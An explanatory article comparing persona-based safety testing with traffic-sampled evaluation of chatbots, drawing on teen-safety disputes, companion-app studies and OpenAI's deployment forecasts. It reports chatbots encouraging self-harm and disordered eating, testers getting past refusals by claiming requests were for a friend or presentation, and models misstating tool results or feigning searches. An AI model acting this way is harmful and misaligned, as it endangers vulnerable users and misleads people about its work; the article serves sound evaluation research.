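# Persona-based scenario testing versus population-representative evaluation of AI systems

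## What does each kind of test set out to measure?

Persona-based scenario testing and population-representative evaluation both examine how an AI system treats its users. In persona-based testing, evaluators put a small set of invented users through chosen situations and judge the system's replies. In population-representative evaluation, they sample people or conversations to estimate how often something happens in a stated population. AI companies and outside watchdogs sometimes apply both methods to the same product, and the two failure rates can differ by a factor of forty or more even when both are correct.

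A dispute in October 2026 over how ChatGPT answers teenagers in distress illustrates why. In August, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings and safeguards for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts through its own accounts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that after the launch ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a conversation in which a tester posing as a 13-year-old, on a new account linked to a parent's, talked for 15 minutes about harming herself, and the parent's account received no alert.

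OpenAI disputed the method. On referrals, it cited larger-scale data that showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the same period, according to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026).

Both statements can be true. The Institute counted only the moments when its testers thought a referral was due, in conversations its staff had made up. OpenAI was describing real use by minors. A rise in hotline messages could come from better recognition of distress, from more distressed teenagers, or from hotline numbers shown to teenagers who didn't need them. Neither figure measures how many real teenagers needed a referral and didn't get one.

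### The working vocabulary

A *persona* is a written description of one invented user, including their age, circumstances, aims and way of speaking. A *scenario* is the situation a tester puts that persona in, with a starting message and often a planned course of conversation. The two are easy to confuse, as when the Institute's director, Tom Siegel, told NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that his team had created "personas of teens in crisis situations". But the same invented 15-year-old might ask for help with chemistry in one scenario and hint at suicidal thoughts in another, and a chatbot may handle the first perfectly and the second badly. A failure rate from such a test therefore measures how the chatbot handles a persona in a particular scenario, and is weak evidence of how it handles that persona in general.

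Testers can play a persona through a test account or have a simulated user play it. A *test account*, also called a sock puppet, is opened under an invented identity to see how a live product treats such a user. A *simulated user* is a language model that writes the user's side of the conversation, either on instructions or after special training. Its *fidelity* is how closely its behavior, and the test results it produces, match those of real users. A *judge*, human or model, then rates each reply against a written standard.

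These stand-ins do not all interact with the same product. Torney points out in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that most evaluations call the underlying model directly through a programming interface, which leaves out the safety classifiers, memory and parental controls of the product teenagers use. So staff at the Institute, where Torney heads assessments, hold conversations through test accounts. Torney concedes that a researcher using such an account "still isn't a teen living their life alongside the product".

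Parental alerts may depend on how long an account has been in use. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that more than a dozen new accounts produced no alerts in explicit conversations about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, while accounts with weeks of sensitive conversation did produce some. OpenAI objected that linking a parent's account takes several hours and that the testers hadn't waited long enough. Siegel replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still sent no alerts. Whoever is right about the linking, a persona that specifies a girl's age and state of mind but not how long she has had the account leaves out something that may affect how the product responds.

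Population-representative evaluation uses a *traffic sample*, a random sample of real conversations or messages from a deployed system. Evaluators use it to estimate *prevalence*, the share of all conversations, messages or users that involve some event. A *conditional failure rate* is how often the system fails with one kind of user or in one kind of situation. A new model has no traffic before release, so OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a workaround. Evaluators take recent conversations between real users and the old model, delete the model's last reply, have the new model write another, and count the failures.

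### Four things a sample can represent

People on both sides call their tests representative, but they don't always mean the same thing by the word. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a model, describes one test set as "representative of challenging examples from production data" and says a paragraph later that its error rates are not representative of average production traffic. Both statements are correct because the set represents the hard cases, not traffic as a whole. An evaluation might be meant to represent any of at least four populations.

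The widest is the general public. A polling firm can sample it, but a good sample of the public may be a poor sample of a product's users. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's own survey, 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot and 40% mentioned ChatGPT, so a perfectly drawn panel of children would include a third who had never used a chatbot of any kind. Persona research often aims at this widest target without much thought. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 studies from leading AI and language-processing conferences and found that 43% aimed at an undifferentiated general population, while only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative at all. (Their corpus also includes experiments that assign the persona to the model. In user testing the persona is always on the human side of the conversation.)

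A product's users are a second population, and its traffic is a third. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but that only 0.01% of messages do. The share of users is higher because one message with such signs is enough to count a user, while the user's other messages lower the share of messages. The share of messages equals the share of users multiplied by the ratio of flagged messages per affected user to total messages per average user. Here that ratio is one to seven, so if the average user sent 35 messages a week, the average affected user would send five flagged ones.

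An evaluator who samples messages at random gets an accurate picture of messages but, if careless, will understate the proportion of people involved by a factor of seven. Sampling one conversation per user would represent users fairly but misrepresent the workload, because heavy users generate more of it. Any traffic sample also represents only the conversations the evaluator is allowed to read. For the GPT-5.6 forecasts, OpenAI drew uniformly from ChatGPT conversations but left out users who do not allow their data to be used for improving models, and all conversations involving images or other media. If people who confide suicidal thoughts opt out more often than others, which seems possible, the sample will contain too few of them.

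Finally, to study cases in which people are harmed, an evaluator starts from the failure and works back through complaints, incident reports or court files. The GPT-5.6 card's factuality test, which consists of conversations that users had flagged as containing errors, is a mild example. A collection like this can show what failures look like and whether a new model repeats them, but it can't show how often they occur, because it doesn't include a sample of the conversations that went well. It also misses everyone who was misled and didn't notice.

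Many safety tests try to approximate this fourth population by picking cases that look likely to go wrong, rather than by sampling from it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests for users under 18 built partly from some of the most challenging examples in real use, and cautions against reading the scores as estimates of how often failures occur in typical use. The scores also don't quite estimate how often the model fails distressed teenagers, because an ordinary conversation with one is probably easier than those in the test set.

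### Where the two approaches come from

Personas began in software design. In the late 1990s the designer Alan Cooper urged programmers to build for a few invented people, described in detail, rather than for "the user", a figure vague enough to justify any feature. He wanted design teams to have a definite person in mind, so it hardly mattered how many such people existed. Early personas were based on interviews, surveys and ethnographic work with small samples, as Batzner and colleagues recount, and even when designers could later use social media data to build them from large numbers of users, researchers often did not check whether the personas captured the population behind them.

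Medical schools had earlier developed a similar method for a different reason. They trained actors to present the same symptoms and history to each student, so that differences in the students' performance could not come from differences in the patients. Test accounts have a related origin in fair-housing audits, where matched testers of different races ask about the same apartment. In 2014, Christian Sandvig and co-authors extended this approach to online platforms, where accounts that differ in one respect can show whether the platform treats them differently. With both actors and test accounts, the tester controls what varies and can therefore say what caused a difference in treatment.

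Survey sampling deliberately gives up that control. The statistician selects respondents at random, with known probabilities, because otherwise a few thousand answers could not support a statement about millions of people with a valid margin of error. When a small subgroup matters, the statistician can sample it separately as a *stratum*, which guarantees that some of its members are included.

Much of the current argument about AI testing comes from expecting one kind of test to measure what the other is designed to measure. A random sample can show how common an outcome is, but not what would have happened if a particular girl had said she was 19. Test accounts can make that comparison, but they were never meant to measure prevalence.

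### A formula for expected harm

The two kinds of result fit together in one expression. Divide the population into groups that do not overlap, and then

expected harm = sum over groups of (population share × conditional failure rate × severity).

Population share is the fraction of conversations that come from the group. The conditional failure rate is the fraction of those conversations in which the system fails. Severity is how bad a failure is for someone in the group, on a scale the evaluator can justify. The result is harm per conversation, and multiplying it by the number of conversations gives total harm.

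Take a chatbot with two groups of users, and for the moment count every failure as equally severe.

| Group | Share of conversations | Conditional failure rate | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 98% | 0.1% | 980 |
| Vulnerable users | 2% | 10% | 2,000 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.298% | 2,980 |

A large traffic sample gives a failure rate of about 0.3% across all conversations. A persona-based test of the second group, the vulnerable users, gives a rate of 10% if its personas behave as those users do. Both rates are accurate, so the company can truthfully cite the first and a watchdog the second.

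Neither number determines the other. The traffic rate would be 0.298% whether the chatbot failed all users equally often or failed vulnerable users 14.9% of the time and ordinary users never. A persona result of 10% would mean 200 failures with vulnerable users per million conversations if they made up 0.2% of traffic, and 20,000 if they made up 20%. In the table, the 2% of conversations that involve vulnerable users produce two thirds of the failures. If a failure with a vulnerable user is ten times as severe as one with an ordinary user, vulnerable users bear about 95% of the expected harm.

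The traffic rate can also change while the chatbot stays the same. If the vulnerable group grows from 2% to 4% of conversations, the overall failure rate rises from about 0.3% to about 0.5%, even though the rate for each kind of user is unchanged. For similar reasons, a trend in hotline messages is hard to interpret without knowing who was using the product.

Real figures are harder to interpret. In the mental-health category, OpenAI found that about 0.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke policy in conversations with adversarial simulated users, and forecast from replayed traffic that about 0.02% of its turns would do so in deployment. The gap is roughly 45-fold, a little wider than in the example. The 0.9% can't be used as the conditional failure rate to solve for the population share, because the designers built the simulated users around cases that earlier models had handled badly, so they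 don't represent any group of real people. The forecast failure rate of 0.02% is also higher than OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, which suggests that "mental health" covers more in one measurement than in the other, or that some of the flagged replies are false alarms.

The Institute's figure of more than one in four is a rate per warranted referral, so using it in the formula requires the share of all conversations in which a referral is warranted. The share of users who are teenagers is not a substitute, because most of what teenagers ask a chatbot has nothing to do with a crisis.

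A more basic disagreement is whether population share should count at all. Under the formula, a system can treat a very small group badly without affecting the total much. Users who make up one conversation in ten thousand, and whom the system fails half the time, add only 50 failures per million conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets out a rating method that is partly consistent with the formula. It grades each harm by likelihood and consequence, and notes that a failure rate tolerable in a niche product can affect an enormous number of children in a popular one. But a severe harm rates as "High" risk even when it is unlikely, and the Institute requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, however rare they are. On that view, each kind of user is owed a minimum standard, and the conditional failure rate is the relevant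 measure. Someone deciding where a fixed safety budget would prevent the most harm has good reason to want the population shares as well.

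## How is a persona-based test built, and what does it show?

A persona-based test measures how often an AI system fails under conditions the test's designers choose. They pick a risk, write personas and scenarios, decide whether a person or a language model will play the user, run the conversations, judge the replies and report the failure rate. Any of these choices can change the rate. The scenario probably has the largest effect, though what the judge knows about the user can matter nearly as much.

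### The risk and the persona

Designers usually start from a harm that clinicians or journalists have already described. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots only on suicidal thoughts, so that clinicians could define a safe reply. Clinicians also chose how many of the 100 personas would be at each level of suicide risk: 30 high, 30 medium, 30 low, and 10 with no risk as a control group. Within each group, the team assigned other traits at random and independently, including age, gender, financial stress, isolation and willingness to disclose. Language models then filled in biographies and suggested opening lines, and clinicians checked the results. The personas have no race, and the model playing them never sees their names, because the team feared it would act out stereotypes.

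Assigning traits independently makes it easier to separate their effects. If isolated personas get worse replies, poverty is unlikely to be the reason, because they are on average no poorer than the rest. But isolation and poverty often go together in real people, and no general-purpose chatbot has users of whom 90% are at some risk of suicide, as 90% of these 100 personas are. The average over all the personas therefore reflects the mix the designers chose, and only the results for separate risk levels have much chance of carrying over to a real group.

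Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, used fewer personas and described them more fully. They tested Replika, an app whose chatbot acts as a friend or romantic partner, with five kinds of user that earlier research had identified as vulnerable or dangerous: people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or an eating disorder, and incels, men in an online subculture that blames women for their lack of partners. For each kind, three language models drafted "persona description cards" covering the person's background, experiences and emotions, personality, goals and boundaries, and way of speaking. A clinical psychologist picked the best drafts and consistently preferred ChatGPT's. The nine final cards described a man and a woman for each kind of user except incels, who had one card, for a man.

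Juneja and Lomidze then asked the model that would play the personas to complete standard psychological questionnaires in character. Every persona scored above the usual cutoff, most of them far above it. The two PTSD personas scored 77 and 72 out of 80 on a questionnaire with a cutoff of 33, and both anxious personas scored 20 out of 21. So the model can portray illness consistently, but mostly very severe illness. A failure rate from these personas is weak evidence about someone just over the cutoff.

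### The scenario

A dangerous subject may never come up if the persona and the chatbot just chat, so designers write scenarios that raise it. Juneja and Lomidze took themes from the research literature and had GPT-4o turn them into 25 scenarios. Each kind of persona had four specific to it, such as a depressed person who wants to withdraw from everyone or a person with an eating disorder who vows to skip meals. The other five applied to all personas and included infidelity, sharing financial details and sexual role-play.

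Each of the nine personas had a warm-up of 40 neutral exchanges and then went through nine scenarios, for a total of 81 scenario conversations. The researchers collected 1,674 message-reply pairs. They reported that 15.2% of replies were harmful, though their breakdown by persona adds up to about 14%. Both figures include the warm-up, which lowers them. Within the scenarios, about 18% of replies were harmful.

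| Kind of persona | Harmful replies, all conversations | Worst of its own four scenarios | Best of its own four scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | 26.6% | Extreme exercise after eating, and feeling judged for not eating: 62.5% each | Hiding restricted eating from family: 43.8% |
| PTSD | 14.5% | Drinking to manage flashbacks: 56.2% | Dissociation: 0% |
| Depression | 11.6% | Withdrawal from other people: 46.9% | Active suicidal thoughts: 0% |
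| Incel | 7.5% | Violent fantasy: 31.2% | Blaming women: 0% |
| Anxiety | 7.3% | 0% in all four | 0% in all four |

For depression and PTSD, failure rates vary far more between scenarios than overall rates do between kinds of persona. A tester who ran the depressed personas only through the scenario with active suicidal thoughts would have seen no failures and might have concluded that Replika was safe for depressed people. In the four scenarios specific to depressed personas, most failures came when the persona wanted to shut everyone else out and Replika presented itself as enough company. For anxiety, all the failures came from the shared scenarios rather than the ones specific to anxious personas.

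One shared scenario, in which the persona brings a knife into sexual role-play, had a large effect on the total. In that scenario, 48.6% of Replika's replies were harmful. If the scenario conversations were equally long, as the published percentages suggest, it accounted for about 30% of the harmful replies in the study. Without it, the overall rate would drop from about 14% to about 11%. The accounts were in Replika's boyfriend or girlfriend mode, which may have made such role-play easier to continue.

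The study is more informative about how Replika fails than about how often. About 91% of its replies supported or echoed what the persona had said. These replies were usually harmless, but when a persona said it intended to do something risky, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful. When one persona planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika promised support "in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what". Replies that changed the subject or set a limit were rarely harmful, but they made up less than 5% of the total.

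The researchers repeated the test on Character.ai, another companion app, and found 35.7% of 1,586 replies harmful. Because the personas and scenarios were the same, the difference between the apps is easier to interpret than either rate alone. But Character.ai users choose from many characters, some deliberately cruel. The researchers picked two neutral ones, so the result describes those characters better than the app as a whole.

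*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides a better way to compare the effect of the user with the effect of the chatbot. The study combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six intents, such as seeking reassurance, becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot, or wanting help with something risky. Each of the 30 resulting users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations, and a judge scored the chatbot's behavior from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

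Since every combination appears equally often, the published statistics can be used to estimate roughly how much of the variation in scores each factor accounts for. The estimate is the factor's F statistic, which measures its effect relative to chance variation, multiplied by its degrees of freedom. The choice of chatbot comes to 819. Vulnerability comes to 423, intent to 133, and the pairing of the two to 348, for a total of about 905 for the user. So who the user was and what they wanted made slightly more difference than which of nine chatbots replied, even though those chatbots ranged from nearly faultless to broadly concerning. A different choice of users or chatbots would shift this balance.

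The value of 348 for the pairing of diagnosis and intent means that testers can't predict the result from a diagnosis alone. Personas with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally got fairly safe replies, except when they sought dependence or help with a risky action. The team also tested psychologically healthy personas with the same six intents, and they got significantly less concerning replies. Without this control, the scores might reflect only the provocative requests.

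### The player

Someone or something then has to play the persona. Staff of the Youth AI Safety Institute played it themselves when they tested ChatGPT for Teens, and *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) describes reports that contractors for Meta used fake teen accounts to test rival chatbots. A human tester can react to what the chatbot has just written and work inside the real product. Belli and colleagues decided against human testers because the work is expensive, doesn't scale and raises ethical questions. They also rejected fixed scripts, which can't respond to the chatbot's answers.

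That leaves simulated users, but the most capable models are not always suited to the role. AI companies train their models to end the conversation or suggest a helpline when a user brings up self-harm, and a model may do this even when it is playing the person in distress. Juneja and Lomidze tested seven models on whether they stayed consistent with the persona cards and whether they could sustain sensitive role-play without frequent refusals, disclaimers or redirection to helplines. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash on both grounds.

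Selecting a simulated user for carrying on may affect the result, though it is hard to see how the test could have run otherwise. The simulated user may carry on where a real person would have hesitated or changed the subject. A second model instance pushed in the same direction by scoring each draft message for the persona's voice, relevance to the scenario and continuity, and returning weak drafts with coaching. About a quarter of the drafts triggered a rewrite. Human raters mostly agreed with these decisions, so the check worked as its designers intended. But one of its aims was to keep the simulated user on the dangerous subject, while real users wander off topic.

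The prompt given to the simulated user also matters. In early versions of VERA-MH, simulated users in crisis wrote several paragraphs of correct prose and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team then told the model to match the persona's style and to leave once the chatbot had nothing more to offer. After that change, many simulated users quit in apparent frustration. Weilnhammer and colleagues told their simulated users to stay in character while planning messages likely to produce a safety failure. Clinicians who read samples of these exchanges rated 44% as reading like genuine conversation and only 1% as clearly artificial. But a message can be believable even if few real users would keep pressing in that direction for ten turns.

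*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) tries to give the simulated user a psychology as well as a description. A profile may state that a woman is anxious and misses work without explaining how the two are connected. SimAI uses a theory from psychiatry in which a disorder is a network of experiences that set one another off. It represents each user as a graph whose points are outside events, thoughts, emotions, behaviors and bodily sensations. An arrow between two points means that the first causes, triggers or reinforces the second. In one example, the graph of a 23-year-old with PTSD includes a car accident, the thought that she was in danger, fear, avoidance and missed work.

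One trained model, the Observer, builds the graph from a written profile. A second, the Actor, plays the user according to the graph. A small share of the graph's connections are marked as hidden, because people often don't recognize or admit what drives them. A hidden connection can surface later if the conversation touches on it. To train the Actor, the researchers had the Observer reconstruct a graph from each practice conversation, and rewarded the Actor when that graph closely matched the original, so that it learned to show the connections in how it talks without stating them outright.

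Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to expand 516 published psychotherapy cases into 3,096 profiles. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees then each wrote a patient and spent about 15 minutes interviewing each of four simulators playing that patient. SimAI, the new simulator, got the highest average ratings for authenticity (4.60 out of 5) and for resemblance to people who really seek help (4.47). It did worse at staying in role, scoring 3.87 against 4.47 for the best of the older simulators. Li and colleagues suggest that more varied behavior can look like inconsistency. This is plausible, but the variation may still be a problem for a tester who needs the same persona every time.

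They also ran 42 simulated users through long conversations with three chatbots, supplying the earlier part of each conversation in advance. GPT-4o was the riskiest and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between. In one exchange, GPT-4o reinforced a user's harmful reasoning and encouraged them to act on it. A Claude model was also the safest in the 810 conversations of Weilnhammer and colleagues, whose simulated users worked quite differently. This agreement is some reason to trust the rankings of chatbots more than their scores.

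SimAI's training is somewhat circular because the Observer both supplies the graph and grades the match. A good match shows that the Actor follows the graph, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that real patients work that way. The Actor's first training conversations were also simulated, with one language model as patient and another as therapist. The opinions of 30 people after short interviews can't settle whether simulated users are faithful enough to replace real ones.

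### The conversation

Many failures appear only after the first reply. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that behavior became more concerning as conversations went on, and that it worsened fastest with users who had mania or psychosis. Their stopping rule complicates this finding. A conversation ended as soon as the simulated user judged that the chatbot had clearly failed, or after ten turns. Failed conversations were therefore bound to end on a high score for concerning behavior, while those that lasted all ten turns tended to be ones that had gone well. These effects shift the average score in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious which is stronger.

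The rule also means that the test roughly measures whether a user determined to get a bad reply can get one within ten turns. VERA-MH allows up to 30 turns but lets a disappointed user leave, so a chatbot that is cold and unhelpful from the start may have fewer chances to fail later. VERA-MH partly makes up for this by having the judge rate how supportive the chatbot was.

Earlier use of an account can also affect a test's results. Juneja and Lomidze ran their 40 warm-up exchanges because companion apps often treat new accounts differently from established ones. Parental alerts in ChatGPT similarly seemed to depend on an account's age. VERA-MH starts every conversation afresh and calls the model directly, so it can't detect failures that build up over weeks of use.

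### The judge

A judge needs a standard that different people would apply in the same way. Belli and colleagues divide their standard into up to 35 questions, mostly yes-or-no. The questions cover whether the chatbot notices signs of suicide risk, asks about them, points to human help, is supportive, and is honest about the limits of AI. In each area, the judge checks for the most serious failings first and stops when it finds one, so the rating comes with a reason.

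In the validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians using this scheme reached an agreement of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model judge agreed with them at least as well. The paper notes that clinicians in other recent studies were much less consistent. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate how concerning single replies were, the correlation between two clinicians was only 0.41, and between a clinician and the model judge 0.49. The two studies used different statistics for different tasks, so the gap between them may look larger than it is. But if two clinicians often disagree about whether a reply is concerning, a model that agrees with each of them about equally well hasn't resolved the disagreement.

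GPT-5 judged Replika's replies, and its labels of harmful or harmless matched the researchers' on 86.8% of 250 replies. If those replies were typical of the whole set, labeling every one harmless would have matched about 85% of the time. The difference between a scenario with no harmful replies and one with 60% should be too large for such errors to explain, but the overall rate of 14% or 15% is less certain.

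The choice of models to play the user and judge the replies can also affect the score. When Weilnhammer and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of Claude models for both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.02 to 1.9. This was still below the next-best chatbot's 3.02, although that score came from the original set-up.

Most judges see only the conversation, but some harm depends on user circumstances that the conversation doesn't reveal. Advice to put all spare cash toward a debt may suit a person with savings and be reckless for someone who can barely make the rent. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by giving the persona to the judge. They took questions about health and personal finance from Reddit posts and removed anything about the person asking. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions. People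 with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as income, debt, health and isolation. OpenAI's o3 then rated each reply on a seven-point safety scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular profile.

For highly vulnerable users, ratings of the same replies fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge was given the users' circumstances. For medium-vulnerability users, ratings fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on finance questions. For low-vulnerability users, ratings stayed the same or rose slightly. The pattern was similar for all three chatbots.

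A low score in this experiment means that the advice would be unsafe for that person to follow. It doesn't mean that the chatbot ignored a warning, because the chatbots knew nothing about the user. Real users often mention something about themselves, and Kempermann and colleagues tested whether that would be enough to make the advice safe. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question, ranked either by how relevant professionals thought they were to safety or by how likely 100 regular chatbot users per topic thought they would be to disclose them. The choice of ranking made no significant difference, largely because the lists overlapped. On health topics, they shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts. With more facts in the prompt, ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained between a judge who knew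 the full profile and one who didn't.

The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. Kempermann and colleagues used a single model judge and did not validate it against expert ratings. A model told that a user is poor, ill and isolated might mark down almost any advice. The judge gave slightly higher ratings for some secure users, so a profile doesn't simply make it harsher, but it may still have been rating the profile more than the reply. Checking this would require doctors and financial advisers to score the same replies. The second experiment also relied on what people expected to disclose, which may differ from what they type, and it covered only a single question and answer. A chatbot that asked about the user's situation before giving advice might do better over several turns.

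If the effect is real, it applies to traffic samples too. A judge reading a random real conversation usually knows only what the user chose to write, so the judge may rate a reply as safe when it was dangerous for that user.

### The headline figure

The published percentage depends on what the testers divide by. Juneja and Lomidze count harmful replies as a share of all replies, including those in the warm-up. Belli and colleagues count conversations, and leave out those in which the judge saw no suicide risk. Readers who know only the percentages could easily compare figures that measure different things.

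The best-known example is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025). The center campaigns against online hate and disinformation, and it published the test with demands on OpenAI and lawmakers. Its researchers invented three 13-year-olds: Bridget, who is depressed and has suicidal thoughts; Sophie, who is fixated on losing weight; and Brad, who wants to impress his friends with drink and drugs. They opened a ChatGPT account for each, wrote 20 prompts per persona, and recorded conversations of up to two hours. ChatGPT gave Bridget's account advice on self-harm within two minutes of registration and suicide notes after 72 minutes.

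The researchers were trying to find failures. When ChatGPT refused a request, they claimed it was for a friend or a presentation, which easily got around the refusals. They accepted ChatGPT's suggested follow-ups when they thought more harmful content might result. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the interactions. According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), the chatbot typically warned against the risky activity and then gave detailed, personal plans anyway. These results are good evidence that a determined teenager could have obtained such material in the summer of 2025, a year before ChatGPT for Teens.

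The headline figure of 53% harmful responses comes from a different part of the work. The researchers sent each of the 60 prompts to GPT-4o 20 times through OpenAI's API, without using a teenager's account, and labeled 638 of the 1,200 responses as harmful. One prompt asked about pills and a 13-year-old girl, and several mentioned school or parents, but most gave no hint of the user's age. The campaign's summary, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), describes this as repeating "each test" 20 times, which readers could easily take to mean that the researchers repeated the teenagers' conversations.

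The 1,200 responses also contain less information than their number suggests, because they came from 60 prompts sent 20 times each. Only 36 of the prompts ever produced a harmful response, and those did so about 89% of the time. Sending a prompt 20 times shows that the result is repeatable, but the overall harmful response rate of 53% depends mainly on which prompts the researchers wrote. These range from whether steroids make people taller to requests for methods of suicide, and more questions of the first kind would probably have lowered the figure.

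For the same reason, the 53% figure doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT's replies to teenagers are harmful, or even how often its replies to teenagers in distress are. The center cites surveys of how many teenagers use chatbots for companionship, but these don't measure how many ask questions like the 60 in the test. If one conversation in a thousand contained such a question, and ChatGPT gave harmful replies at the same rate, about 530 conversations per million would include a harmful reply. If one in a hundred did, the number would be 5,300.

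The headline percentage probably understates how often these prompts would have succeeded for a persistent user of the real product. In the recorded conversations, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer, compared with 36 through the programming interface. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suspects that hidden settings made ChatGPT more compliant in its own app, but the longer conversations and the researchers' excuses could also explain some of the difference.

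The center ran a smaller follow-up in October 2025. Futurism reported that GPT-5 gave harmful answers in 63 of 120 cases and GPT-4o in 52, which the center's chief executive took as proof that the newer model was worse. If the models were equally safe, a gap this large would appear by chance about 15% of the time, based on a simple comparison of the two counts. GPT-4o's rate was 43%, ten points lower than in the summer. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect improvements it had made to ChatGPT early that month.

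## How does an evaluation sample real use, and how well does it predict?

The result of a persona-based test depends heavily on the situations its designers think up. An evaluator with access to a product's traffic can instead take situations from real use, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. OpenAI does this in Deployment Simulation, which replays old conversations with an unreleased model. The method forecasts the rate of each kind of failure, and OpenAI can compare the forecast with the real rate a few weeks later. In the one release for which OpenAI has published a blind check, most forecasts were fairly close and a few were badly wrong. Overall, they were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would fail as often as the old one.

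### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release. Evaluators draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and delete everything after the chosen message in each conversation. The new model then writes the next reply, under conditions as close to the live product as the evaluators can make them. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking. The evaluators add any important ones to their list, finalize the grading instructions for every behavior on it, and have a model grade the replies. The share of replies flagged for a behavior is the forecast for that behavior. After release, the evaluators run the same grader on real conversations with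 the new model and compare the two rates.

Suppose a student has asked GPT-5.2 six questions about a chemistry assignment and then asks whether a source is reliable. GPT-5.4 receives the whole exchange, including GPT-5.2's answers, and writes only the reply to the seventh question. The replay therefore can't show how the conversation would have gone if GPT-5.4 had written the earlier answers too. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but their estimates didn't meaningfully improve. That result may hold for ordinary conversations but not for long ones with manic or psychotic users, in which Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots' behavior worsened fastest.

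The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hateful material, unsafe help with self-harm, or replies that reinforce a delusion. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done.

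The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on April 20, after the release. The team did not look at the outcomes until April 21, so the forecasts in the main analysis were blind, but they differ somewhat from the ones OpenAI had at launch.

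A version of GPT-5 graded both the simulated and the real replies. Using the same grader makes the comparison fair but hides the grader's mistakes. If it missed half the replies that encouraged self-harm, it would miss them in both sets, and the forecast could still match the measured rate exactly.

### How close the forecasts came

Over three releases and 20 behaviors, the forecasts had a median error of 1.5 times, according to OpenAI. If a behavior really occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or about 7. Since the real rates ranged from around one to several hundred per 100,000, that is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

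| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
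| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on the tool results, where the rate tripled between the two models and the simulation captured almost all of the increase. It did worst on the last row, where the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Emotional reliance, delusions and self-harm are the behaviors closest to what persona-based tests usually look for, and the forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three.

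The team's main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the simplest forecast, that each behavior would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The results did not support this. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse. The calculator behavior accounts for much of the difference, and without it the two methods would have been nearly level. Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4, both methods had a median error of about 1.5 times.

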